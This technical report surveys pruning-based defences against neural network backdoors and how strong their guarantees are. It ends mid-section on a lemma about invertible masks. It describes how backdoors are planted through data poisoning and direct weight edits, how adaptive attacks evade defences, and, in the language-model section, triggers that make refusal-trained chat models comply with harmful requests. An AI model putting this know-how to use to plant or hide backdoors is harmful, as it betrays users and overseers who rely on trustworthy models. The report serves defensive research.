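# Theoretical guarantees for pruning-based defences against neural network backdoors

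## Backdoors, pruning and what counts as a guarantee

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in the model and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its user expects. Since 2017, researchers have published many such attacks, mostly on image classifiers, and many defences against them. In pruning-based defences, the defender switches off the parts of the network that look responsible for the backdoor. Pruning takes little compute and often succeeds in experiments. It is much less clear when anyone can prove that it will succeed, partly because researchers use the same words for claims of very different strength.

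*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) provides a useful example for this report. Gu and colleagues trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The network classified a plain stop sign correctly, but classified one with the square as a speed-limit sign. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

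Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The backdoored sign network had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honest network of the same design, and an attack success rate of 90.3%. A buyer who compared the two might have noticed that the backdoored network was five points worse on speed-limit signs, but a buyer would not normally have an honest network to compare against.

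A repaired network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify the sign. If it labels the stickered stop sign a warning sign, the attacker's plan fails but the car still drives into the junction. In *BackdoorBench*, a large public comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label.

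### How a backdoor gets in

The attacker may only have access to the training data. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels on the training images. If some of those images show stop signs with a yellow square and are labelled "speed limit", the network also learns to classify stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Checking labels doesn't catch all such poisoning, because in clean-label poisoning the attacker changes the images but not the labels.

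A dishonest supplier has far more ways to insert a backdoor. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, a user sends a network design and a training set to a company, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on some held-back images reaches a target. Those images carry no trigger, so the backdoored network passes. The supplier can poison the data, change the training procedure, or skip training and set the weights by hand. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of trained networks without needing the training data, and reached attack success rates of at least 96% for an accuracy loss of about three points.

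The difference matters for guarantees because a data poisoner influences the weights only through training, so the backdoor carries whatever traces training tends to leave. A supplier who edits the weights directly can avoid those traces. Hong and colleagues argue that defences at the time implicitly assumed poisoning, and that this was why their edited networks evaded many of them.

### What the defender has to work with

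The defender usually has the model's weights (white-box access, as opposed to seeing only its outputs) and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used 500 images, 1% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, used as few as two images per class. For language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly assumes that the defender has the weights but does not know the trigger, the original training data or how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

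The defender can measure clean accuracy but not attack success rate. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) describe this problem in *Fine-Pruning*, the first systematic study of pruning as a defence. In their experiments the backdoor stopped working once they had pruned enough of the network, but they note that a real defender could not tell when that had happened. Researchers can report attack success rates because they planted the backdoor themselves. The buyer of a traffic-sign network has to rely instead on an argument that pruning has removed the backdoor, and a guarantee concerns the quality of that argument.

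### Units, channels and masks

A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes the outputs h of the previous layer, computes a weighted sum w·h, adds a constant bias b and passes the result through a non-linear function. In image networks, most layers are convolutional. A small filter slides across the image, and the map of its responses forms a channel. All units in a channel share one filter, so pruning defences normally keep or remove whole channels.

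A pruning mask m is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, one per unit or channel, where 0 switches the unit off and 1 keeps it. Wu and Wang write the pruned network as f(x; m ⊙ w, b), where each unit's incoming weights are multiplied by its mask entry and the biases are unchanged. They want a mask of only 0s and 1s, but there are too many combinations to try, so they let the entries take any value in between, adjust them step by step as in training, and round at a threshold. Their network has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, which they say explains why a few hundred images are enough to choose a mask, though too few to retrain all the weights well.

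A pruning rule scores each unit to decide which ones to remove. The score is usually based on a pattern shared by earlier backdoored models, such as units that stay inactive on clean data. The traffic-sign network makes this approach plausible, because its last convolutional layer had groups of units that responded only when the square was in the picture.

Whatever score it uses, pruning cannot add units or correct weights, so the result is always a sub-network of the network the attacker supplied. A proof that pruning works must therefore show that some sub-network is both accurate and free of the backdoor, and that the pruning rule finds it from the weights and a handful of clean images.

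### Four claims that sound alike

Let A be an attack, consisting of a backdoored model and its trigger, and let D be a defence, the whole procedure that takes a model and some clean images and returns a pruned model. OK(D, A) means that after D runs on the model in A, the attack success rate is at most a small α and clean accuracy has dropped by at most a small γ. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists".

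The weakest claim is that the defence worked on the attacks in the experiment:

OK(D, A) for each A in a list A₁, …, Aₖ that was complete before D existed.

This is the tested claim. Wu and colleagues provide the model example, testing 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. Dunnett and colleagues tested their masks in 288 settings and say they avoid strong theoretical claims because the optimisation problem is too irregular to analyse. Such results are evidence about the attacks tested, but not about an attacker who has read the paper, because none of those attacks was designed with that knowledge. Wu and colleagues write that later, adaptive work quickly defeats methods based on an observation.

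The obvious improvement is to test against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor against it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, read 183 defence papers and found that about 58% consider one. The resulting claim still rests on tests, though against a longer and better list of attacks. In the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, where small changes to an input fool a model that nobody has tampered with, NIST describes how one team got round 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

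The conditional claim says that the defence works if the backdoor has a certain property P:

∀A: if P(A), then OK(D, A).

This can be a theorem, but it is a conditional guarantee whose value depends entirely on P. Suppose P is "the backdoor is only in units that are inactive on traffic signs without the trigger, and the network does not need those units". Then deleting the inactive units works almost by definition. But the buyer cannot check P without the trigger, and the supplier, who chooses where to put the backdoor, can make P false.

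The bounded claim replaces the property with a limit on what the attacker can do:

∃D ∀A ∈ S: OK(D, A).

Here S might be every attack that poisons at most 86 of the 8,612 images in the traffic-sign dataset, or every trigger smaller than a given patch. Certificates, which are bounds computed for a particular model or prediction, are also guarantees of this type. D is now fixed before A is chosen, so the attacker can study the defence, and the guarantee must hold for the worst attack in S that the attacker can then construct. D still computes the mask last, from the model that the attacker hands over, so the defender commits in advance only to the rule for computing it.

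*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a definition of this kind for detection, the related task of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. One detection strategy must work for all input distributions and all original functions in a class. For each trigger, the attacker may pick the backdoored function that is worst for the defender, but the trigger itself is chosen at random.

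Swapping the two symbols gives a much weaker statement, ∀A ∃D: for every attack, some defence beats it. A decade of attacks and repairs could make that true without producing a defence worth relying on. Tuning also introduces the swap into experiments. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) note in *TARE* that, in the benchmark runs they examined, the pruning threshold for Wu and Wang's method was chosen using the attack success rate on the test set, which no defender can know. In effect, each attack faced its own version of the defence. With a threshold rule that did not use that rate, the method reduced a practically unpoisoned network's accuracy by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

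The conditional and bounded claims are logically the same, since S could be the set of attacks with property P. They differ in whether the user can check the condition. A user who trains the network herself can estimate how many images came from strangers, but she cannot check how a backdoor she has never seen is spread over the units. A proof that every attack within the limit must produce property P would turn a conditional guarantee into a bounded one, and this is the step to look for in work on pruning. The limit must also fit the user's situation, since a cap on poisoned images does not help someone who bought the finished weights.

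The universal claim drops the limit:

∃D ∀A: OK(D, A).

Hong and colleagues think no automatic method can remove every backdoor, just as no tool can automatically strip every piece of malicious code from compiled software. Liu and colleagues had used the same comparison to argue that automatic removal is possible, because a network can be partly retrained by machine, whereas software needs a human to rewrite it. This holds in the extreme case, where adding enough random noise to the weights and training again effectively gives a new network with nothing of the supplier's left in it. But that takes enough trustworthy data and computing power to train from scratch, and a user with both would have had little reason to go to a supplier. Removing every backdoor looks far less plausible with 500 images and a pruning mask. Impossibility theorems also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, some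 backdoors escape every efficient test, which counts against any claim of universal removal that relies on finding the backdoor first.

### Why accuracy belongs inside the guarantee

OK(D, A) contains a condition on clean accuracy because without it all four claims are trivial. If every mask entry is 0, the network gives the same answer to every photograph. The attack success rate is then zero for every possible trigger, unless that answer is "speed limit".

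A combined score does not solve this. Wu and colleagues rate a defence by adding 1 to the drop in attack success rate, subtracting the drop in clean accuracy, and halving the result, counting negative drops as zero. Leaving the traffic-sign network alone scores 0.5, but wiping it, so that it is right on perhaps a third of ordinary signs, scores higher, at about 0.67. A guarantee needs to set a separate minimum for accuracy, as Xu and colleagues also insist.

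When Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences themselves, only one kept accuracy high and attack success near zero on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The others left the backdoor working or badly reduced the model's accuracy. Yet fewer than half of the papers in their survey report clean accuracy.

The accuracy floor also needs a reference point. Researchers usually subtract the repaired model's accuracy from that of the backdoored one, but Xu and colleagues show that this can mislead. Three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks came with a training schedule that never lowered the learning rate, so the backdoored networks started out unusually weak, and defences that retrain the network appeared to improve it. Xu and colleagues instead run the same defence on a twin network, built in the same way with at most ten poisoned images. Seven of eight defences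 lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, so some of the loss has nothing to do with a backdoor.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) includes accuracy in its definition of security. Whenever the suspect model's error rate is at most ε₀, the defence must output a model that has an error rate of at most ε₁ and is distributed almost exactly like a model from an ideal source that the attacker never touched. For example, given any traffic-sign network that misreads at most 11% of ordinary signs, the defence could be required to return one that misreads at most 15%, with the supplier's choice of network having almost no influence on which one it returns.

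## How pruning defences turn an observation into a removal rule

If a defender had the trigger, she would know what to prune. She could run the same photographs through the traffic-sign network with and without the yellow square and see which channels reacted to it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, turned this comparison into a number, the trigger-activated change. For one channel it is the average, over a set of test images x, of

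‖F(x) − F(δ(x))‖₂

where F(x) is the channel's output on image x and F(δ(x)) is its output on the same image with the trigger added. A defender cannot compute this, so each pruning rule substitutes a score that she can. The justification for the substitute is an observed regularity, a pattern that researchers have found in the backdoored models they have studied so far.

### Units that stay silent on clean data

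Liu and colleagues proposed the earliest of these rules in 2018. They attributed the traffic-sign network's sticker-only units to spare capacity, arguing that a network can learn the attacker's task without getting worse at its own only if it has units its own task does not need. They rebuilt two other published attacks and found silent units there as well. One attack made a face recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The other used a noise pattern to make a speech recognition network report each spoken digit as the next one up.

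Each unit's score is its average activation, or output, on clean inputs. The defender removes units one at a time, starting with the lowest score, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. She stops when accuracy has fallen further than she is willing to accept. Liu and colleagues applied the rule only to the last convolutional layer, where pruning has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

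The networks went through roughly three phases during pruning. The early removals changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those units. Then attack success collapsed while clean accuracy barely moved. Finally, pruning reached units that ordinary inputs needed, and accuracy fell. Attack success collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the units in the layer had been removed. When pruning stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The rate remained highest for traffic signs partly because that attack had no target label, so any misread sign with a sticker on it counted as a success.

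The stopping test measures only clean accuracy, so the rule works only if sorting the units by average activation puts those the backdoor needs before those the ordinary task needs. This was true of most of the backdoor units in these three networks, but Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can change the order.

They then added fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs. Training changes a unit's weights only if some input activates the unit, so clean data leaves the silent units unchanged. When they pruned first and then fine-tuned, attack success fell to 0%, 2% and 29% on the three tasks, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 0.2 points.

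### Units that are easy to disturb

In 2021, Wu and Wang multiplied each unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to increase the loss on clean images as much as possible. (Training tries to reduce the loss, which is high when the network gives wrong answers.) They did this to a clean network and two backdoored ones, one with a fixed trigger and the other with a different trigger for each image. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one, and most of these mistakes were predictions of the attacker's label, although no image contained a trigger.

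This might happen as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose that on an ordinary stop sign the weighted sum w·h entering a sticker-detecting unit is 0.9 and the bias is −1. The total is −0.1, so the unit outputs 0 and looks harmless. With ε = 0.4, the worst disturbance raises the weights by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%. The total becomes 1.26 − 0.6 = 0.66, and the unit responds as if the sign had a sticker on it.

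Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, looks for a pruning mask under which such disturbances do little damage:

min over m in [0,1]ⁿ of { α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

L is the average loss on the clean images and n is the number of units. The first term is the masked network's loss without disturbance, and the second is its loss under the worst disturbance. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weights, and higher values favour clean accuracy over resistance to disturbance. In the example, lowering the unit's mask entry from 1 to 0 leaves a total of 0.36 − 0.6 = −0.24 even under the worst disturbance, so the unit stays silent. The change does not raise the first term, because the unit was already silent on ordinary signs.

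The algorithm starts with every mask entry at 1. For each small batch of clean images, it draws random disturbances, moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips them to the range ±ε. Then it moves the mask one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective and clips the entries to between 0 and 1. After many repetitions, it sets entries below a threshold to 0 and the rest to 1. Many modern networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output and could cancel the disturbances. In those networks, Wu and Wang disturb the rescaling parameters instead.

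In a CIFAR-10 test with six attacks and 500 clean images, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from about 98% to about 1%, and clean accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-Pruning left the average at about 21% in the same test, with a success rate of 65% for an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image.

The maximum in the objective is taken over disturbances of the units up to size ε, while the attacker chooses triggers and weights, so the objective gives no worst-case guarantee against the attacker. The algorithm also takes only one step towards that maximum in each round. Even with an exact solution, a guarantee about triggers would need a further theorem that every backdoor, in every network the attacker could supply, makes some unit sensitive to these disturbances.

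### Channels with outlying gain

Zheng and colleagues' own rule needs no data at all. It uses the Lipschitz constant of a function g, which is the smallest L such that

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

In other words, L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in its input. A trigger is a small change to the image that causes a large change in the output, so Zheng and colleagues expected the channels that detect it to have unusually large constants. The exact constant of a channel is hard to compute, but it is easy to bound. For channel k in layer l,

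constant of channel k ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

where w_k holds the weights leading into the channel, and σ(W), the spectral norm, is the most that a layer's weight matrix W can stretch any vector. The usual non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers by 0, never magnifies a difference and so drops out of the product.

All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers. To rank them, the defender only needs the norm of each channel's own weights, σ(W_k). For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues rearrange the filter into a matrix and take its spectral norm, which approximates the true value and is much cheaper. The rule removes channel k if

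σ(W_k) > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these norms within the layer, and u is a number that the defender sets. If a layer's norms average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then u = 3 removes every channel with a norm above 1.6.

With u = 3 on CIFAR-10, average attack success over seven attacks fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points. With u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, attack success fell from 97.47% to 1.89%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.04 points. The pruning took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. The evidence for the regularity was thinner. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the bound and the trigger-activated change, but they plotted it only for the channels of one network with one simple backdoor. The best u also depends on the network design. It was about 9 for VGG-16,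 but that value failed on the other designs, and they recommend a value between 3 and 4 when in doubt.

The bound guarantees that a channel with small weights cannot react strongly to a small trigger. But a channel with large weights may have nothing to do with a trigger, and many weak reactions can add up. The rule can also remove only a limited share of each layer, because its cut-off is relative to the rest of the layer. In any list of numbers, at most a share 1/(1 + u²) can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. For u = 3 that is 10%, or 51 channels in a layer of 512. Part of any backdoor that uses more than a tenth of the channels in every layer will therefore survive.

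### Unlearning, and the size of the weights

In 2023 and 2024 two groups tried to make the backdoor units stand out before pruning them. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) first trains the network in reverse on clean images, raising the loss until the network has forgotten much of its ordinary task. Then it tries to restore accuracy by adjusting a mask with one entry per filter (the set of weights behind one channel). Because the mask can only turn whole filters up or down, the network has to compensate for its lost features by reusing units that had served the backdoor. A mask entry near 0 marks a filter that consists mostly of such reused units. The defender then deletes the marked filters from the original network.

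Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, started from the size of the weights. Training usually includes a small pressure that shrinks weights, so filters with large weights tend to be the ones that matter. In backdoored networks, Li and colleagues found that most of the filters serving the backdoor had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance for clean accuracy. Their explanation is that these filters hold extra weights that only the trigger uses. The core of their method finds a mask by minimising

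L(m) + λ · Σⱼ ‖θⱼ‖₂ · mⱼ

where L(m) is the masked network's loss on clean images, ‖θⱼ‖₂ is the size of filter j, mⱼ is its mask entry and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the size of a filter, so the search drops large filters that contribute little to accuracy. This was enough against simple attacks, but some newer attacks produced backdoor filters with small weights. Li and colleagues therefore shrink the clean units first, so that the others stand out, and add a second mask that protects the filters most important for accuracy.

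They compared the rules on ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Their own method left an average attack success rate of 4.0%, compared with 14.3% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 21.4% for Lipschitz pruning and 60.2% for Fine-Pruning. The paper reports an average of 7.6% for reconstructive pruning, but its ten results average 5.8%. On seven of the attacks, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Lipschitz pruning both left about 4%. Lipschitz pruning left between 59% and 66% on the other three, which work on the network's internal features or learn the trigger together with the weights.

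None of these scores is the trigger-activated change itself, and Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, report that existing scores often agree poorly with it. They estimate the change directly, but only in the last layer before the network picks a class. For each class k they look for the shortest vector that, added to the internal representation of every clean image, makes the network choose k:

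min ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(s + x̂ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image i and every class j other than k

Here x̂ᵢ is the representation of image i and w_j holds the weights for class j. They prove that a solution exists if the representation has enough dimensions and the class weights are sufficiently independent. The attacker's class tends to need an unusually short vector, because the attacker has trained the network to reach that class after a small change. In their tests, this vector closely resembled the trigger-activated change. They use the vector to retrain the network, not to prune it.

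### A mask and its inverse

The pruning rules above mainly check that the network still works after the suspicious units are removed. In September 2025, Dunnett and colleagues added a check that the backdoor still works in a network that keeps those units but loses the ones for the ordinary task. They learn one mask that should remove the backdoor and an inverse mask that should remove the ordinary task.

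The inverse cannot simply swap every 0 and 1. That would divide the network into two separate networks, each needing some channels in every layer, whereas a good mask removes only a few channels. So each channel gets two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number a decides which side the channel belongs to, and s decides how far both sides share it. With g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1, the two masks are

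mask = g(k(a − ½)) + s · g(k(½ − a))

inverse = g(k(½ − a)) + s · g(k(a − ½))

Dunnett and colleagues set k = 20, which makes the curve steep. A channel with a = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a mask entry of almost exactly 1 and an inverse entry of almost exactly 0, and with a = 0.1 the two values swap. If s = 1, both entries equal 1 whatever a is, and the channel stays in both networks. In their experiments, between 0.2% and 13% of channels were outside the shared part. They also prove that the two masks become exact opposites as s goes to 0 and k grows, but this proof doesn't cover backdoors.

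To learn a and s, they need a way to compare the answers of two networks. If q and r are two lists of class probabilities, their dot product ⟨q, r⟩ is close to 1 when both put nearly all their probability on the same class, and close to 0 when they favour different ones. From this come two losses:

Agree(q, r) = −log⟨q, r⟩ and Disagree(q, r) = −log(1 − ⟨q, r⟩)

Let f be the network the attacker supplied, f_m the network under the mask and f_inv the network under the inverse. The first stage uses only clean images to adjust a and s until f_m agrees with f and f_inv disagrees with f, so the inverse network can no longer do the ordinary task. A penalty on s, with strength λ, keeps the channels from all ending up in the shared part.

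The method then alternates between two problems. The inner problem invents a substitute for the missing trigger. For each clean image x, it searches for a change δ to the pixels that minimises

Disagree(f(x + δ), f(x)) + Agree(f(x + δ), f_inv(x + δ))

The change to the input must make the supplied network switch its answer and make the inverse network give the same new answer. The inverse network has lost the ordinary task, so a change that moves both networks to the same wrong label probably works through the backdoor. On the traffic-sign network, the change would be like a sticker computed separately for each photograph.

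The outer problem adjusts a and s so that the masked network ignores these changes. It minimises

Agree(f_m(x), f(x)) + Agree(f_m(x + δ), f(x)) + Disagree(f_inv(x + δ), f(x)) + Agree(f(x + δ), f_inv(x + δ)) + Disagree(f_inv(x), f(x)) + λ · (average of s)

The first two terms push the masked network to give the original answer with and without the change. The next three push the inverse network to retain the backdoor behaviour. After each mask adjustment, the method recomputes the changes from scratch, and λ rises from 0 to 10 during the process.

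The defence depends on the inner problem finding something close to the real backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues give data, but no proof, that it does. They measured the share of invented changes that made the model give an image the attacker's label. In most cases this share was higher than chance, and where it was higher, attack success after pruning was lower. These results are encouraging, but a defender cannot repeat the measurement because she does not know the attacker's label.

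The 288 test settings combine eight attacks with four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They are a good test of how well the method works across networks and datasets, but all eight attacks came from earlier papers. Dunnett and colleagues compared the method with six other pruning methods and three that rely on fine-tuning. The fine-tuning methods include FT-SAM, which looks for weights whose accuracy survives small changes, and SAU, which trains the network to resist invented triggers. The table gives median attack success rates in per cent, followed by the median share of the original clean accuracy lost in the repair.

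| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5 (lost 3.2) | 6.0 (lost 6.2) | 12.4 (lost 0.4) |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 51.4 (lost 0.0) | 25.2 (lost 0.0) | 16.7 (lost 0.0) |
| Reconstructive pruning | 71.1 (lost 0.0) | 80.6 (lost 0.0) | 80.6 (lost 0.0) |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 (lost 17.3) | 4.7 (lost 9.8) | 4.2 (lost 6.5) |
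| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 4.6 (lost 19.0) | 4.8 (lost 3.6) | 3.3 (lost 0.0) |
| SAU (fine-tuning) | 1.9 (lost 23.5) | 2.0 (lost 11.6) | 2.3 (lost 4.5) |

The other three pruning methods left medians between 32% and 79%. Invertible masks are clearly the best pruning method at stopping the attack, but they also reduce accuracy the most. With two images per class, a network that classified 90% of ordinary signs correctly would typically fall to about 74%. The masks' advantage over fine-tuning is that they label more triggered inputs correctly when there are only two images per class. The share labelled correctly was then 39% below the original clean accuracy, against 55% to 58% below for the fine-tuning methods. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better on this measure too.

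Some individual failures were severe. On one network with 10 images per class, raising λ from 10 to 15 raised attack success from 1.1% to 52.1% for an attack with a different trigger for each image. Leaving out the initial stage gave a similar rate of 56.1% for the same attack. On a subset of ImageNet, with 100 images per class, the simplest attack, a fixed patch, kept a median success rate of 63%, compared with less than 10% on the three main datasets. Dunnett and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer, which has no convolutional channels. It worked against two attacks but left the third with a success rate of about 70%. They also report no gain in robustness against an attacker who adjusts the trigger after the repair.

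### Damping neurons in a language model

The most recent design prunes chat models that have learned to refuse harmful requests. The attacker's trigger makes these models comply, rather than output a wrong label. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) first examines how such triggers behave. They usually worked anywhere in the prompt, and fragments of them often worked too, though less well. The paper then compares the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In the early layers, the states for a harmful request with a trigger resembled those for other harmful requests, but in the middle layers they moved towards those for harmless requests.

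The method uses this second observation to search for a trigger. It starts from three exclamation marks and changes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time to find a three-token string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would help, and keeps the best of a random batch of candidates. A string counts as a trigger if it makes the model comply with enough of the harmful requests.

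The second half of the method picks the neurons to suppress. For each neuron, the defender computes its average activation on ordinary prompts, A_normal, and on harmful requests with the found strings, A_trig. She marks the neuron if both averages are positive and

A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

or if the two averages have opposite signs and differ by more than η. The second condition applies only to two of the three weight matrices in each block, because in the third a non-linear function follows and negative values matter less. The thresholds vary by model, and the researchers chose them to keep the number of marked neurons reasonable. The method then multiplies the weights of the marked neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor. In the terms of a pruning mask, the entries are close to 0 but not equal to it. The list of settings gives the factor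 as 0.01 and the text recommends 0.1. The difference matters, because the model's usefulness fell sharply at very small values.

The tests covered five models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and four attacks, two of which edit the weights directly. Over 712 harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 65.18% to 2.90% with the strings the defence found and to 2.52% with the attackers' own triggers. The best of seven other defences, further training on safe answers, left it at 22.61%. Results ranged from 0.01% to 9.39% across models. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the average fell from 56.53% to 7.33%. The repaired models kept on average about 97% of their performance on conversation, coding and everyday instructions.

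Two features of the design make these numbers weaker evidence about a real defender. A found string was accepted if it reached 90% of the success rate of the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender does not have. The search is also adapted from a technique for finding strings that make ordinary, untampered chat models comply, so the strings it finds may have no connection with the backdoor. Most of them were gibberish that did not resemble the real triggers. The drop to 2.52% on the real triggers suggests that the found strings and the backdoor did involve many of the same neurons in these models. But the method depends on this overlap, which is also only an observed regularity.

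### The rules side by side

A defender can compute each score in this table without the trigger. The observation beside it is the only reason to think that the score identifies the backdoor.

| Method | Source | Observation in backdoored models | Score or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Liu and colleagues | Backdoor units stay silent on clean inputs | Average activation on clean inputs; remove the lowest first |
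| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Wu and Wang | Small disturbances of the units cause errors towards the attacker's label | Mask entry learned under the worst disturbance; remove low entries |
| Lipschitz pruning | Zheng and colleagues | Channels that react to the trigger have unusually large weight norms | Spectral norm of the channel's weights; remove if above μ + u·s |
| Reconstructive pruning | *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* | After unlearning, the network reuses backdoor units to recover accuracy | Mask entry after recovery; remove low entries |
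| Magnitude-based pruning | Li and colleagues | Backdoor filters are larger than their importance for accuracy explains | Mask entry learned with a penalty on filter size; remove low entries |
| Invertible masks | Dunnett and colleagues | A small set of channels carries the backdoor and still works when the ordinary task is gone | Mask entry that resists invented triggers while the inverse mask keeps them working |
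| Neuron damping in language models | *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* | Triggers make harmful requests look harmless inside the model | Change in average activation when a found string is present; damp the largest changes |

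## What a penalty term can and cannot prove

Most of these rules fit one formula. The defender chooses the mask m that minimises

L(m) + λ · R(m)

where L(m) is the masked network's loss on the clean images, R(m) is a regulariser and λ sets its weight. A regulariser is a penalty that pushes the repaired network towards a property that researchers associate with clean networks. In magnitude-based pruning, R(m) is the total size of the filters that the mask keeps. In Adversarial Neuron Pruning, it is the loss under the worst disturbance. Rules that score each unit separately fit too, if R(m) adds up a number for how suspicious each remaining unit looks. Lipschitz pruning uses no images, so it has only the second term.

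The defender would prefer to solve a different problem, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, write down before they replace it with one she can solve:

(share of clean images misclassified) + λ · (attack success rate)

R(m) stands in for the attack success rate, which she cannot measure.

### Three links in a proof

A proof that such a defence satisfies OK(D, A) needs three parts:

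- The optimisation link: the algorithm returns a mask for which L(m) + λ · R(m) is close to its minimum.
- The generalisation link: a masked network that makes few mistakes on the defender's clean images also makes few on new clean images.
- The security link: if R(m) is low enough, the attack success rate is at most α for every attack in a stated set S.

Generalisation is the easiest of these, because the defender can measure clean accuracy. Suppose she sets aside n clean images and does not use them to choose the mask. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives

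true error ≤ error on the n images + √(ln(1/p) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − p. For 250 images and p = 5%, the extra term is 7.7 percentage points, and for 2,500 images it is 2.4. If she uses every image to choose the mask, the proof has to cover all the masks she might have chosen. A network with 4,810 neurons, like the one in Wu and Wang's experiments, has 2⁴⁸¹⁰ of them. The simplest bound of this kind adds 4,810 · ln 2 to ln(1/p), which for 500 images allows a gap of 183 points and so proves nothing. Getting the gap down to 5 points would take about 670,000 images.

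Finding the best set of filters to prune is hard. In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, Li, Yu and Yi (2024) removed filters from a backdoored network one at a time and recorded how much the clean loss and the backdoor loss rose. Removing some filters raised both. They also note that the effects of removing several filters do not simply add up, so a defender cannot find the best mask by ranking filters. Instead, they train a reinforcement-learning agent to search for it, rewarding the agent for raising the backdoor loss while keeping the clean loss low. Computing the backdoor loss requires a trigger, which they reconstruct from the network with an earlier method, so even a good search relies on an estimate of the trigger.

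Even a defence with perfect optimisation and generalisation can leave the backdoor in place. In *MEDIC*, Xu, Tao and colleagues train a new network of the same design to reproduce the old one's internal activations on clean images. Using a simple two-layer network, they prove a smaller upper bound on test loss for this cloning than for training from scratch on the same few images. But a perfect clone would meet that bound and still contain the backdoor, and they acknowledge that faithful cloning would probably copy it. So for each image they copy only the neurons that matter to its classification, which reduced the average attack success rate after cloning from 36% to 8.5%. They also prove a security guarantee, that cloning removes one general type of backdoor, but the attacker decides whether the backdoor is of that type.

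For the pruning rules in the table, only observations link R to security, since no theorem shows that every possible backdoor raises R. Wu and Wang explain why disturbing the neurons should expose a backdoor, but they assume that the backdoor neuron is almost inactive on clean inputs, which is itself only an observed regularity.

### A lemma about masks

The paper on invertible masks contains a formal result, so it is worth checking which link it belongs to. Dunnett and colleagues prove that for every channel

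|mask + inverse − 1| ≤ 2s

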